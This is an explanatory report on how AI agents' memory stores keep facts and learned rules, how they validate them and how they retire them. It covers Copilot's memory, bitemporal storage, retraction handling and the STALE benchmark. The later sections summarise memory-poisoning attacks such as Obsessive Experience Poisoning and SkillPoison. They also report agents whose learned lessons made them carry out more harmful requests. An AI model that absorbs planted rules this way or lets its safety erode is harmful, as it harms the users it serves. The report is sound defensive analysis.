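GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary that hosts software projects, uses both a check and a lifetime in the memory of its coding assistant, Copilot. When GitHub (2026) released the memory as a public preview in January, customers had to switch it on. Since March it has been on by default for individual subscribers. Copilot's agents write down facts about a repository, which is a project's collection of files, and use them in later tasks. In *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot*, GitHub gives this example of an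 entry:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Subject | API version synchronization |
| Fact | The version number must match in the client library, the server and the documentation |
| Citations | Line 12 of a client file, line 8 of a server file, line 37 of the reference manual |
| Reason | A mismatch can break the connection or cause subtle bugs |

At the start of a session, the system puts the repository's most recent entries into the prompt, with an instruction to check each entry's cited lines before applying it. If the code contradicts an entry, or a cited location doesn't exist, the prompt encourages the agent to store a corrected version. If the cited code supports the entry and the entry is useful, the prompt encourages the agent to store it again, which refreshes its timestamp. According to the documentation for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, the agent in newer versions can upvote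 a verified entry instead of storing a duplicate, and downvote an outdated one.

The agent checks each stored fact against the current branch. A branch is a parallel version of the code, and a fact can be true on one and false on another. Some branches never become part of the main project, so a store that settled each fact permanently would have to track what happened to every branch. GitHub considered a separate service that would do this and expire stale entries, but rejected it as too complex and expensive. Checking a fact just before use takes only a few file reads, which added no significant delay in GitHub's tests.

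According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot also deletes any entry that goes unused for 28 days, and may reset the timer whenever it successfully validates and uses the entry. The launch announcement mentioned only automatic expiry after 28 days, which suggests a hard limit. With renewal, however, an entry can last as long as agents keep using it and it keeps passing the check.

Asking Copilot to forget something doesn't delete it. The agent downvotes the entry where voting is available, and the user has to delete it in the settings. According to GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI* (2026), repository administrators can also switch the memory off, which stops Copilot from storing or reading facts but doesn't delete existing ones.

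### What GitHub's tests measured

All the published results come from GitHub itself. In randomised comparisons with real users, developers merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memory and 83% when it had none. For the code reviewer, positive feedback on comments was 77% with memory and 75% without. The reported p-values are below 0.00001 for both differences, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The comparisons don't show how much the citation check or the 28-day limit contributed, because no group used the same memory without them.

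In a separate test, GitHub planted false memories that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent locations. GitHub reports that the agents consistently checked the citations, found the contradictions and corrected the entries, but it doesn't say how many cases it ran. These errors were easier to catch because checking the cited location exposes them. The published test doesn't show what happens when a false rule cites real and relevant code.

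In GitHub's own example, the three cited lines can show that the version numbers match today, but not that they must match. A false rule could pass in the same way. For example, an entry might cite two files that use an old library as evidence that every database call must go through it. Both citations would be accurate, but they wouldn't justify a rule about every call. To catch the error, the agent would have to search the rest of the repository for counterexamples, which takes far more than a few file reads.

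GitHub claims in *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026) that "stale or inaccurate context is never used". That seems too strong. In GitHub's January description, a prompt tells the model to check entries before using them, and the model may do this badly or skip it. Software could at least confirm that the cited lines exist and haven't changed, since that needs no judgement.

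### What could replace the cited code

Code is unusually good evidence for a claim about code. The configuration file usually settles which port a program uses, because the program reads its port from that file. A web page only describes something outside itself, so it can be wrong, as the supplier's page was until 10 May.

For F1, the nearest equivalent to a cited line is the live page together with the quoted passage. Before the agent answers a refund question, the software fetches the page and looks for the sentence about 60 days. If it is still there, the entry passes. If it is gone, the agent has to read the page again, since the supplier may only have reworded the sentence. If the page fails to load, the agent should treat F1 as unchecked.

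Checking the entry at each use can take more or fewer fetches than refetching on a schedule, depending on how often the agent needs it. If customers ask about this supplier 20 times a day, checking at each use takes 20 fetches a day, while a weekly schedule takes one a week. If they ask once every three months, checking at each use takes one fetch in that time, while the weekly schedule takes 13. A shop could combine the two, with a weekly fetch for ordinary questions and a fresh check before any refund.

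A live check gives little protection against an attacker who controls the page. As long as the attacker leaves the false text in place, the agent will find it and confirm the entry. An independent source, such as the signed contract, would be a better check for claims that involve money.

User preferences are even harder to check. GitHub stores them with citations that may include the user's own words, and Copilot uses its "best judgment" to decide whether a preference still applies. A quotation proves that the user once said something, but only the user can confirm that they haven't changed their mind. The agent can ask when the answer would matter, or infer a change when the user keeps rewriting its formal emails in a casual tone. Many changes are never stated explicitly, a problem that the benchmark *STALE* (2026) was built to test.

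### Storing what a check finds

If the agent rereads the page on 10 May and finds 30 days instead of 60, the store should keep the old figure as evidence, but it will then contain two answers.

Bitemporal databases store two time intervals with each entry: valid time, when the fact is true, and recorded time, when the database treats that version as current. *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) applies this method to agent memory. Each interval includes its start and excludes its end, and an empty end means the interval is still open. An update closes the recorded time of the old version and creates a new version. Deleting an entry also closes intervals without removing any data.

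The rows below show what the store should hold after 10 May, first if the page was wrong and then if the supplier changed its terms.

| Case | Value | Valid time | Recorded time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The page was wrong | 60 days | Unknown start, open | 28 March to 10 May |
| | 30 days | Unknown start, open | 10 May, open |
| The supplier changed its terms | 60 days | Unknown start, open | 28 March to 10 May |
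| | 60 days | Unknown start to 10 May | 10 May, open |
| | 30 days | 10 May, open | 10 May, open |

In both cases, the agent had 60 days on file on 20 April. According to what the shop knows now, the terms that applied that day were 30 days if the page was wrong and 60 days if the supplier later changed its terms. A store with only one date per entry can't distinguish what was on file on a given day from what applied that day.

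The dates are only as reliable as their source. In the graph-based design, the calling program typically supplies the conversation's timestamp as the valid time, which has the same weakness as copying a page's fetch date. An open interval means only that nobody has recorded an end, so the fact may no longer hold. For expiry, the system also needs a date by which someone has to check the entry again.

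### MemStrata's results

In *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, Yadav (2026) measured how well two-time storage works once a new value arrives. The paper presents MemStrata, a product of Yadav's company. In MemStrata, a language model reduces a statement to a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the supplier's return window", "is" and "60 days". If a later statement has the same subject and relation but a different object, a fixed rule closes the old entry's valid time and opens the new entry. Retrieval then considers only open entries.

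The rule doesn't rely on embeddings, because they are bad at finding contradictions. In a sample of labelled pairs, 22 contradictions had an average similarity of 0.81 to the original statement, and 32 restatements averaged 0.80. Changing "60" to "30" alters a sentence less than rephrasing it does, so a similarity threshold can't separate corrections from repetitions.

Yadav tested the system on 90 pairs of template sentences about software, in four groups. The sentences in each pair differed in only one value, and the system received the newer sentence second. *Temporal Validity on Real Software Histories* (Yadav, 2026) repeated the test with 130 real corrections from GitHub projects. The table compares MemStrata with ordinary retrieval by similarity. For the templates, it gives the range over the four groups.

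| Measure | Templates: ordinary retrieval | Templates: MemStrata | GitHub fixes: ordinary retrieval | GitHub fixes: MemStrata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, when the model may decline to answer | 20–43% | 95–100% | 57% | 91% |
| Correct, when it must answer | 63–85% | 93–100% | 62% | 98.5% |
| Old value given, when it may decline | 5–30% | 0–3% | 26% | 2% |
| Old value given, when it must answer | 15–40% | 0–3% | 36% | 0–1.5% |

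Much of the gap in the first row for the templates comes from the model refusing to choose between two contradictory values. For a refund decision, a refusal is better than a confident wrong answer, so the share of old values is a fairer measure of harm. MemStrata reduces that share almost to zero. A baseline in which a language model reordered the retrieved entries did no better than ordinary retrieval on old values and took about eight times as long.

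But none of the baselines showed the model each entry's date, so the tests don't show how much of the benefit a simple date label would have brought. The answers also came from one small model with seven billion parameters, and a stronger one might behave differently.

MemStrata's main weakness is in reducing ordinary sentences to a subject, relation and object. On the templates, the new value correctly replaced the old one in about 97% of cases. On a set of contradictions written in free prose, the model could extract matching triples in only about 44% of cases. MemStrata answered 62% of the questions on that set correctly, against 74% for the more elaborate baseline. Yadav left the set out of the main results as a flawed test, but a returns policy on a web page looks more like free prose than a template. The GitHub study has a related limit, because it kept only the 18% of its initial 707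 issues in which a fix changed a single value that MemStrata's extractor could handle.

The GitHub study also showed that even a fixed rule can fail if it defines "different" badly. The program ignored capitalization and punctuation when it compared values, so it treated a change from "/API" to "/api" as a repetition and kept the old value. Yadav corrected this bug during the study.

MemStrata can act only when it receives a new value. If the agent never rereads the supplier's page, F1's valid time stays open and retrieval keeps returning 60 days.

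### Dropping the least useful entries

Some systems limit the size of the store instead of the age of its entries. When the store is full, they discard the oldest entry, the one the agent used least recently or least often, or the one that scores lowest on some measure of usefulness.

Reddy (2026), in *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, compared such policies on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks such as putting a clean apple in the fridge. After each task, the agent stored a summary of what it had done and whether it had succeeded. Reddy's own method, TraceRetain, scores entries by features such as success, age, frequency of use and similarity to other entries. One version uses fixed weights, and another tunes them by automated search. An agent without memory had 88 successes out of 100. With room for 50 entries, all the bounded policies did better, ending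 between 94 and 99, but there was no clear difference between them, and even random eviction reached 96.

Reddy then added three failed attempts at the same task after every genuine entry, so 75% of the writes were distractors. Precision in the table is the share of retrieved entries (up to five per task) that described a success on the same or a closely related task.

| Policy | Successes out of 100: clean, then with distractors | Precision: clean, then with distractors |
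|---|---|---|
| TraceRetain, tuned weights | 97, 97 | 16.9%, 16.6% |
| TraceRetain, fixed weights | 99, 96 | 16.1%, 15.4% |
| Keep everything | 99, 95 | 20.2%, 12.4% |
| Discard the oldest | 97, 94 | 15.8%, 3.8% |
| No memory | 88, 88 | 0%, 0% |

The differences in precision are large, but those in success are not, and the confidence intervals of the four memory policies overlap. The distractor test was run only once, and Reddy acknowledges that it was built to favour the method. The distractors carried a failure label, and TraceRetain scores failed attempts lower.

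R1 would have no such label. The agent recorded three accepted refunds, so by TraceRetain's measures the rule would look successful, specific and frequently used. Eviction by usefulness can keep a store small and remove failed attempts, but it would probably keep R1 and might discard a true rule that the agent rarely needs.

### Why use alone should not renew an entry

Many designs reset an entry's age whenever the agent retrieves it. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a decay function that measures time from the last successful retrieval. *Memory lifecycle*, a page in the documentation of the database company SurrealDB, gives the example of a three-week-old work goal that fades "unless retrieval keeps using it". This is reasonable for an old goal, since lack of use suggests that the goal no longer matters, but how recently an entry was used is a poor test of whether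 it is true.

Suppose refund requests for the supplier arrive at random, one every five days on average, and each makes the agent retrieve R1. The rule expires only after 28 days without a request. A gap between requests has a probability of e^(−28/5), about 0.4%, of lasting that long, so the rule lasts 5 × (e^(28/5) − 1) days on average, or about 3.7 years. A true rule that the agent needs twice a year, perhaps for product recalls, has an 86% chance of expiring before its first use. Under this policy, an entry's lifetime depends on how often it is retrieved, so a false rule about a common request can last for years.

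Copilot's condition is stricter because the timer can reset only after successful validation. The protection therefore depends on how good the check is. For a user preference, the check is the model's own judgement. For R1, a check like Copilot's would find the three refund records correct and renew the rule even after 10 May, because those refunds did take place.

The system should therefore record when an entry was last used separately from when it was last verified, and let only verification postpone its expiry. The verification must also be a test that a false entry could fail. For R1, that means following the dependency edges from the refund records back to F1 and rereading the supplier's page.

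## Noticing that a source has been corrected or retracted

Expiry dates and scheduled rereads are set in advance, so an agent needs other signals to learn of a correction before the next read. The table lists five kinds of signal, starting with the one that relies least on a model's judgement.

| Signal | How the system finds the affected entry | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A machine-readable notice that names the document by an identifier | Software compares the identifier with those in the provenance records | Most sources never issue one, and a copy may have lost the identifier |
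| A changed or missing page | Software compares the hash, then looks for the quoted passage | The cause may be a new advertisement or a broken server, and some publishers leave a wrong original online |
| Another source that contradicts the entry | A model judges whether both statements concern the same thing | The new source may be the wrong one, or both may be right in different circumstances |
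| A user's correction | A model works out which entry the user means | The user may be vague, mistaken or dishonest |
| A remark that implies a change | A model infers the change from general knowledge | The remark may share no words with the entry, or have another explanation |

This order suits facts about the outside world, but users are the best source on their own preferences, so "I've stopped eating meat" should override any older entry. A customer who tells the shop's agent that the supplier accepts returns for 90 days, however, may be saying so only to get a refund. A precise notice can justify retracting an entry automatically, while a weaker signal is a reason to reread the source. Even a precise notice may not show which other entries it affects. For example, the effects of a security advisory can be several steps removed from the component it names.

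### How a retraction notice reaches a reader

Retracted scientific papers make a good test case because the notice is public and dated. Most papers have a DOI, a permanent code that identifies the document. Retraction Watch, a news site about retractions, maintains a database of retracted papers, which Crossref, an organisation that registers DOIs, distributes as a file. Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) used this file to build their sample in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* The file gives each article's DOI, title and journal, and information about the nature of the retraction. If a fact entry's provenance record includes the DOI, software can match the notice to the entry exactly, without a language model.

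The file also lists articles that have raised concerns but that no journal has retracted, so the software has to check the type of notice as well as the DOI. Some journals publish the retraction as a separate document with its own DOI, so an agent that rereads only the original may miss it. Publishers also use different labels, including "correction", "erratum" and "expression of concern", for overlapping reasons. In MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025), Retraction Watch cofounder Ivan Oransky declines to call the database comprehensive, because people have to compile accurate entries by hand.

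Copies of a paper often lack its correction or retraction notice. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, searched peS2o, a collection of scientific papers for training language models, and estimated that it contains about 12,200 retracted papers. In a sample of 145 of them, 79% had no mention of the retraction anywhere in the collection. By contrast, the public catalogue OpenAlex flagged 392 of a separate sample of 397 retracted papers. These figures are estimates, since Gracia matched papers by title and year, and a single AI model did most of the study's reading and judging.

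A preprint, a version that researchers post themselves, usually has its own identifier, so a notice for the journal article won't match it. A saved PDF doesn't update after someone downloads it, and a summary may have no identifier. Catching these cases requires a link in the provenance record from the copy to the published article.

Rereading the original can confirm an error. The European Union publishes corrections to its laws as separate documents, called corrigenda, and leaves the original publication unchanged. For example, the original French text of one directive requires certain records to be kept for at least one year, while the corrected text requires two. Gracia looked for 2,082 such corrections in a legal training dataset and found that 95.5% of the passages still had the error. An agent would have to check the consolidated version, which includes the corrections, to catch the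 error.

A retraction also doesn't always mean that the findings are false. Among the retracted papers that Gracia matched, the notice cited errors or unreliable results for 27%, plagiarism for 11% and duplicate publication for 10%. A paper retracted because two journals published it may still be accurate, so the system should store the reason for a retraction with the notice.

### Chatbots and research tools given retracted papers

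A system can go on relying on a retracted paper for three reasons:

- **Delivery failure:** the notice never reaches the system.
- **Matching failure:** the notice arrives, but the system doesn't connect it with the paper or the entry.
- **Use failure:** the system makes the connection and relies on the paper anyway.

Each type of failure needs a different repair, such as a feed of notices, better identifiers, or a rule that blocks the entry. But most tests record only the final answer, so they can't always show which failure occurred.

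Thelwall and colleagues gave a model the titles and abstracts of 217 widely discussed articles. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) later asked three other models a direct question about 161 of them. The medical researcher Weikuan Gu and his team tested ChatGPT, and MIT Technology Review reported on their test and ran its own on four research tools, using the same papers. Konradin Metze and colleagues tested 21 chatbots, as Retraction Watch reports in *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) compared nine free tools.

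| Test | Sample | Question | Result | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thelwall and colleagues | 217 articles, 173 of them retracted | Rate the article's quality (30 times each) | None of 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction | No |
| Thelwall | 161 retracted articles | Has this article been retracted? | 18%, 16% and 12% recognised, depending on the model | No |
| Gu's team | 21 retracted papers | Questions based on the papers | Answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in three | Not stated |
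| MIT Technology Review | The same 21 | Questions based on the papers | Elicit cited 5, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18, all without a warning | Yes |
| Metze's team | 132 references, 50 of them retracted | Which of these have been retracted? | On average, fewer than half of the 50 found | Not stated |
| Labenbacher and colleagues | 15 retracted articles | Two topic searches, a summary, whether the article was retracted, and why | All five answers right for 0 to 8 articles, depending on the tool | Not stated for each tool |

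The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. The 2025 result of zero mentions also has limits as evidence, because the model, ChatGPT 4o-mini, had no web access and the prompt asked it to rate an article's quality without asking about retractions. In a follow-up, Thelwall and colleagues took 61 claims from retracted articles and asked the model ten times whether each was true. About two-thirds of the answers were at least partly positive. Some of the claims may be true, because other research can support them, but one, from a paper the journal retracted in 2012, concerned a cheetah species known only from a forged fossil.

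Asking directly about retraction rules out the possibility that the model knew of it but had no reason to mention it. Thelwall chose articles that journals had retracted before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended. All three models identified the same 14 articles as retracted, and fewer than one would be expected by chance, so some information about retractions had evidently entered their weights. Thelwall suggests that a model may forget this information or store it in a way that an article's title and abstract don't usually bring up. The second would be a matching failure inside the weights, but the test can't rule out a delivery failure for articles whose retraction was rarely mentioned in the training data.

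Metze's results are a clearer sign of poor matching. The 50 retracted papers were by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with a very large number of retractions. The chatbots wrongly flagged almost 18% of his valid papers, but only about 4.5% of valid papers by other people called J. Boldt. They seem to have associated the retractions with Boldt himself more than with particular papers. An agent that matched retractions to its memory store this way would discard good entries along with bad ones.

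The three offline models did much better when the notice was in the text. Three articles in Thelwall's comparison set turned out to have "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles, and eight of the models' nine answers recognised the retraction. Gracia tested labels more systematically, using 59 corrections to EU law. Five models were given the published passage and the corrected one side by side and had to choose which applied. They chose the corrected passage in 53% of cases, about what guessing would give. When each passage had a date and a label identifying it as the original text or the corrigendum, the share rose to 93%, and to at least 99% for the four larger models. The labels made the task easy, but the results show that a capable model rarely ignores a plain notice placed beside the text it concerns.

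Searching doesn't guarantee that an AI system receives the retraction notice. Christian Salem, a cofounder of Consensus, told MIT Technology Review that until recently its search engine hadn't had great retraction data. The company added data from publishers, other aggregators, its own web crawling and Retraction Watch. In a repeat of the test two months later, Consensus cited five of the 21 retracted papers, down from 18. This is the best evidence that notices weren't reaching the tool, because the result changed after the company added more retraction data. But the sample was small, and the tool isn't consistent. When Labenbacher and colleagues asked Consensus each question twice, the correctness of its answer changed about a quarter of the time.

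In two informal tests by librarians, AI research tools sometimes missed retractions. In MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation*, Consensus returned a retracted article without a warning, although it linked to a publisher's page that had one. Tay, in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, found that Undermind could often report a retraction if its record of the title included the word "RETRACTED", but failed if it didn't. OpenAI's and Google's Deep Research tools, which search the wider web, did well in the same tests.

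The comparison by Labenbacher and colleagues is harder to interpret. The six general chatbots got all five answers right for between four and eight of the 15 articles, while the three tools for researchers did so for none. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that some of the specialised tools rely on databases that are not kept up to date, but say they can't tell from their results whether missing data or faulty reasoning caused the errors. Under their scoring, a tool could also pass the topic searches by not finding the retracted article, and it failed if it described the article as "heavily criticized" without saying that the journal had retracted it.

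Catching errors quickly will matter more as AI systems take over parts of research. Chauhan (2026) argues in *Dead Science Walking* that an automated research system can produce hundreds or thousands of hypotheses before human scientists correct an error, and proposes that developers test whether such systems take account of retractions.

### Changes that nobody announces

People seldom announce in conversation that a fact about them has changed. A user who cycles to work might later ask for advice about a broken leg without mentioning the bicycle. The shop's agent could face the same problem if a customer complained that the supplier refused a parcel after five weeks. The refusal suggests that the return window is shorter than 60 days, but the supplier may instead have refused the parcel because it was damaged.

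*STALE*, a benchmark released in May 2026, tests this kind of implicit conflict in conversations between a user and an assistant. Suppose an earlier message supports a value v for an attribute a of the user, such as "commutes by bicycle". A later message m creates an implicit conflict if it meets two conditions:

- Together with general knowledge K, m implies that v no longer holds, written m ⊨_K ¬v(a).
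- Neither m nor any other message since the earlier one explicitly negates or corrects v.

The second condition excludes phrases such as "I no longer" and "actually, I now", so the benchmark's scores don't apply to users who correct the assistant outright.

The conflicts come in two types. In a co-referential conflict, both messages concern the same attribute. For example, a user who lives in Seattle mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In a propagated conflict, a change in one attribute undermines another, as when a broken leg rules out a cycling commute.

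To build each scenario, one model writes a persona and an earlier message, and another writes a later message that conflicts with the first. A third model rejects pairs that are implausible, don't really conflict or make the conflict too obvious. The researchers then turn both messages into longer dialogues and place them in a history of mostly unrelated conversations, up to 150,000 tokens (word fragments) long. Human experts reviewed and edited all 400 scenarios.

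Each scenario has three separate questions:

- **Recognising the change:** does the user still commute by bicycle?
- **Resisting the old premise:** since the user rides every day, can you write a maintenance plan?
- **Adapting later behaviour:** can you suggest a commute plan for this week?

In the table, the first figure in each pair is for co-referential conflicts and the second for propagated ones.

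| System | Recognises the change | Resists the old premise | Adapts its behaviour | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92%, 69% | 30%, 14% | 71%, 55% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76%, 42% | 4%, 3.5% | 39%, 23% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35%, 9% | 2%, 2% | 29%, 17% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30%, 9.5% | 0%, 0% | 11%, 1.5% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 52.5%, 21.5% | 1%, 0.5% | 23.5%, 7.5% | 17.8% |
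| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 91%, 89% | 78%, 75% | 32%, 43% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026, was the best of the models tested without a memory system, though later models may score higher. Its prompt contained the whole conversation, so its errors weren't delivery failures. In co-referential conflicts, it usually recognised the change when asked about it, but when a misleading question assumed the old information, it accepted that premise 70% of the time. This looks like a use failure, because the model was able to make the connection. But each question was sent in a separate call, so the model may not have made the connection when answering the misleading one.

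With LightMem, a memory system that stores and retrieves parts of the conversation, the researchers could see more of the process. All three kinds of failure may have contributed:

- Retrieval missed the newer evidence in 22.5% of cases for the first two questions and 32.2% for the third, which is a delivery failure at the moment of answering.
- When LightMem stored the new evidence, the old evidence was among the three closest entries in 60.5% of cases, but the system judged only 3.3% of those old entries to need an update. That is a matching failure.
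- When the newer evidence did reach the model, the answer was still wrong in 56% of cases for recognition, 99% for the misleading premise and 79% for adaptation. Some of these may be use failures, but the model may also not have seen that one entry invalidated the other.

This problem differs from retrieving an entry the system has already marked invalid, because LightMem left most of the old entries unmarked.

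Another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, graded the answers and agreed with human graders 95.8% of the time. Some of the conflicts are debatable. In one example, a user who lived in Portland finds a bark scorpion in a boot after a spell of dry heat, and the assistant is supposed to infer that the user has moved away. But the user could be on holiday, so a careful assistant would ask.

*STALE* proposes a remedy, CUPMem, that resolves conflicts when new information arrives rather than when the assistant answers. A model compares the new information with older entries and decides whether to keep each one, mark it stale, replace it or mark its current value as unknown. It also checks related attributes, such as the user's commute after news of a move. When the assistant answers, it treats only active entries as current, and the system blocks any premise that depends on a stale or unknown one. Marking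 the value as unknown would suit the complaint about the refused parcel, because the agent would stop quoting 60 days until it had reread the supplier's page.

CUPMem raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, mostly by improving how well it recognised changes and resisted outdated premises. It scored only 32% and 43% on adapting behaviour, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro without a memory system. The same researchers built both the benchmark and CUPMem, although they fixed CUPMem's list of attributes before the evaluation and kept it separate from the list used for the scenarios.

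Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, try to close that gap by checking the assistant's draft reply. If a user no longer lives in Seattle, a draft that lists weekend outings around the city is wrong, but checking its explicit claims would miss the error because it never states where the user lives. Their system therefore starts from the facts that have changed and tests whether the draft is consistent with each one. A model proposes each change from an old value to a new one and quotes evidence for both. Ordinary code then confirms that each quotation matches a stored entry and that the newer entry has a later date. The code can't confirm that the new fact replaces the old one, so the system relies on the model's judgement for that.

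The system scored 73.6% on *STALE*, compared with 68.6% for its predecessor. A control with the same evidence and number of model calls, but without this handling of changes, scored 69.2%, so most of the gain came from the new step. The scores aren't directly comparable with CUPMem's, because Sun and He used a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, to write the drafts. The system brought no improvement on a harder set of 120 scenarios they built separately.

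A search for similar text often misses an implied update, because the update may share no words with either the question or the old entry. Sun and He added a search for remarks that sound like life changes, then looked through earlier sessions for the facts each one might affect. In their development sample, this raised the share of cases in which retrieval found both the old statement and its update from 12.5% to 70.8%. Across all 400 scenarios, the share was 58%.

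## Finding the learned rules that do harm

Correction notices and changed pages concern facts. On 10 May the supplier's corrected page shows that F1 is wrong, but nobody publishes a correction for R1, "Approve this supplier's refunds up to 60 days", because the agent wrote that rule itself. If the store has a chain of dependency edges from F1 to R1, the system can follow it to find R1. If the edges are missing, or if a harmful rule was never based on a false fact, the shop has to find the rule by its effects on the agent's work.

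### How agents turn experience into rules

In Reflexion (2023), the agent reflects on its failed attempts so that it can plan better. ExpeL (2024) collects many trials and extracts general insights to reuse on other tasks.

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that researchers still used as a test case in 2026. After each task, a language model reads the record of the run and judges whether it succeeded, without access to the right answer. The system then draws strategies from successful runs and warnings from failed ones. For a new task, it retrieves the lessons closest in meaning and adds them to the agent's instructions. It stores new lessons alongside the old ones and has no step that removes any. In one version, the agent also attempts the same task five times and compares the attempts, which helps to distinguish a sound method from one that worked by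 luck.

On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites, the lessons raised the success rate of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 46.7% to 53.9%, and comparing five attempts raised it to 56.3%. Learned rules can help, so an audit has to find the harmful ones without discarding the rest.

Some agents keep a playbook, a running document of advice that they edit as they work. If a model rewrites the whole document each time, it can lose most of the content. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a playbook that shrank from 18,282 tokens to 122 in a single step. The agent's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had reached with no playbook. The paper's system, ACE, keeps the playbook as a list of separate items. Each item has an identifier and counters for how often the agent marked it as helpful or harmful, and ordinary code merges the changes. An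 audit needs such identifiers because nobody can test a rule if each update rewrites it into a new paragraph.

Other agents save whole procedures as skills. *DRIVE* (2026) describes a web agent that turns a failed run into a skill by asking a model whether the same plan could have succeeded with a different way of working through the site. The model answers from the record of the failed run, so the skill starts as a guess about what would have happened.

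### Why a rule is harder to check than a fact

The agent can check F1 against a sentence on the supplier's page, but no page contains R1. The model itself inferred that general rule from three refund records, which are accurate.

R1 also has no stated scope. It doesn't mention damaged goods, sale items or trade customers, and it has no end date. The agent may have learned it from one kind of order and may apply it to another.

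Past success is weak evidence for such a rule. The conditions that led to the success may have ended, as they would have if the supplier had really cut its window on 10 May. The success may also have had nothing to do with the rule. For example, the three refunds may never have tested the 60-day limit, but ACE's counters could still show that R1 was helpful three times and never harmful.

*Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026), a study of robot memory, reports a similar case. A robot had to place a pen in a holder. In four of its seven successful training runs, the success signal came during a late adjustment to a pen that already seemed to be standing in place. The stored lesson recommended such adjustments, with a caveat that they might not have caused the success. With that lesson in memory, the robot succeeded in 5 of 20 test runs. This score doesn't prove that the lesson caused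 the failures, but the robot couldn't tell from the training runs whether the lesson helped.

### Bad rules that nobody planted

Agents often misread their own failures. In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) chose tasks that each model had already failed three times. Three learning systems, including ReasoningBank, had to learn from failed runs alone, without correct answers or verdicts. The researchers read the resulting updates from two models, Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and looked for four kinds of error, several of which could appear in one update. The ranges below cover the different models, systems and benchmarks.

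| Error | Example | Share of updates |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for a harmful action | Treating an exhaustive search that wasted the budget as a good strategy | 19.7–43.8% |
| Wrong cause of the failure | Taking filters on the wrong category page as proof of having reached the right one | 24.6–53.2% |
| Lost conditions or false certainty | "Go back before a new search" becomes "always go back from a results page" | 19.5–35.1% |
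| Harmful instruction | Give up troubleshooting after three failed explanations, even when repairs remain | 23.0–43.2% |

GPT-5.6 Sol generally made fewer errors, but 23% to 27% of its updates contained a harmful instruction. The setting was deliberately harsh, so an agent that also learns from successes or gets some feedback may do better.

The researchers then kept only the lessons they had verified as correct. With these lessons, the agents solved slightly more of the tasks they had originally failed, but in four of five setups they did no better on new tasks than agents without lessons.

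Rules can also do harm when none of them contains an error. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents collect experience from harmless tasks only, then gave them harmful requests. All seven models carried out more of these requests than before on all three benchmarks. With GPT-4o, the share rose from 37% to 50% on a set of browser tasks. The lessons covered how to complete tasks but included little about when to refuse.

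In a second experiment on the browser tasks, GPT-4o carried out 51% of the harmful requests with the lessons in its prompt and 38% with extra instructions of the same length instead, so the longer prompt was not the cause. Retrieving more lessons at once made the agent less safe. Lessons from tasks that the agent had refused reduced the problem, but they also led it to refuse harmless requests. Because no single lesson causes such a shift, an audit that tests one rule at a time could find every rule harmless.

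### Correct experiences that do not transfer

An attacker can exploit this overgeneralisation. *OEP* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes Obsessive Experience Poisoning, an attack by an ordinary user with no access to the memory store. The attacker submits cases in which an unusual method works, along with a frightening but plausible account of what happens without it. The agent reflects on the cases and writes the general rule itself. One agent learned to prefer whichever diagnosis had the worst consequences. Another learned to check the weather before every travel booking, and did so even for an indoor business meeting.

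The researchers submitted ten such cases and then gave the agent ordinary questions from three benchmarks. The table shows the results for GPT-4o.

| Measure | School mathematics | Medical exams | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent stored the intended rule | 77% | 68% | 85% |
| Agent applied it to later tasks | 59% | 52% | 72% |
| Applied, when the cases had no frightening consequences | 15% | 10% | 18% |
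| Applied, when several models debated each lesson before storing it | 29% | 21% | 31% |

A newer combination, the agent system OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, fell from 99% to 29% correct in mathematics. On tool use it fell only from 100% to 96%, and the main effect was that it took 3.1 steps per task instead of 1.3.

Most of the effect came from the threatened consequences. The published examples give a routine answer and then describe the disaster it caused, so the label "locally correct" makes them sound more harmless than they are. Even so, a model that screened the cases for false or harmful content reduced the attack's success in mathematics only from 59% to 40%, while it kept the success of four other attacks below 15%. In tool use, the agent still applied the learned rule in 72% of tests after 50 harmless queries. But the attack had little effect when most of the cases in the batch the agent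 reflected on were ordinary, so an agent with many honest users would be harder to attack.

### Skills built from real successes

Even successful runs can produce a bad skill. *SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the attacker selects up to 15 verified runs, from different categories of task, in which a certain behaviour was appropriate and affected the outcome. The attacker can't change the runs, but they can attach notes that credit the success to that behaviour. The agent's own software then builds a skill from the annotated runs. Because the behaviour appears in every run while the circumstances vary, the skill tends to keep the behaviour and lose the conditions that made it appropriate.

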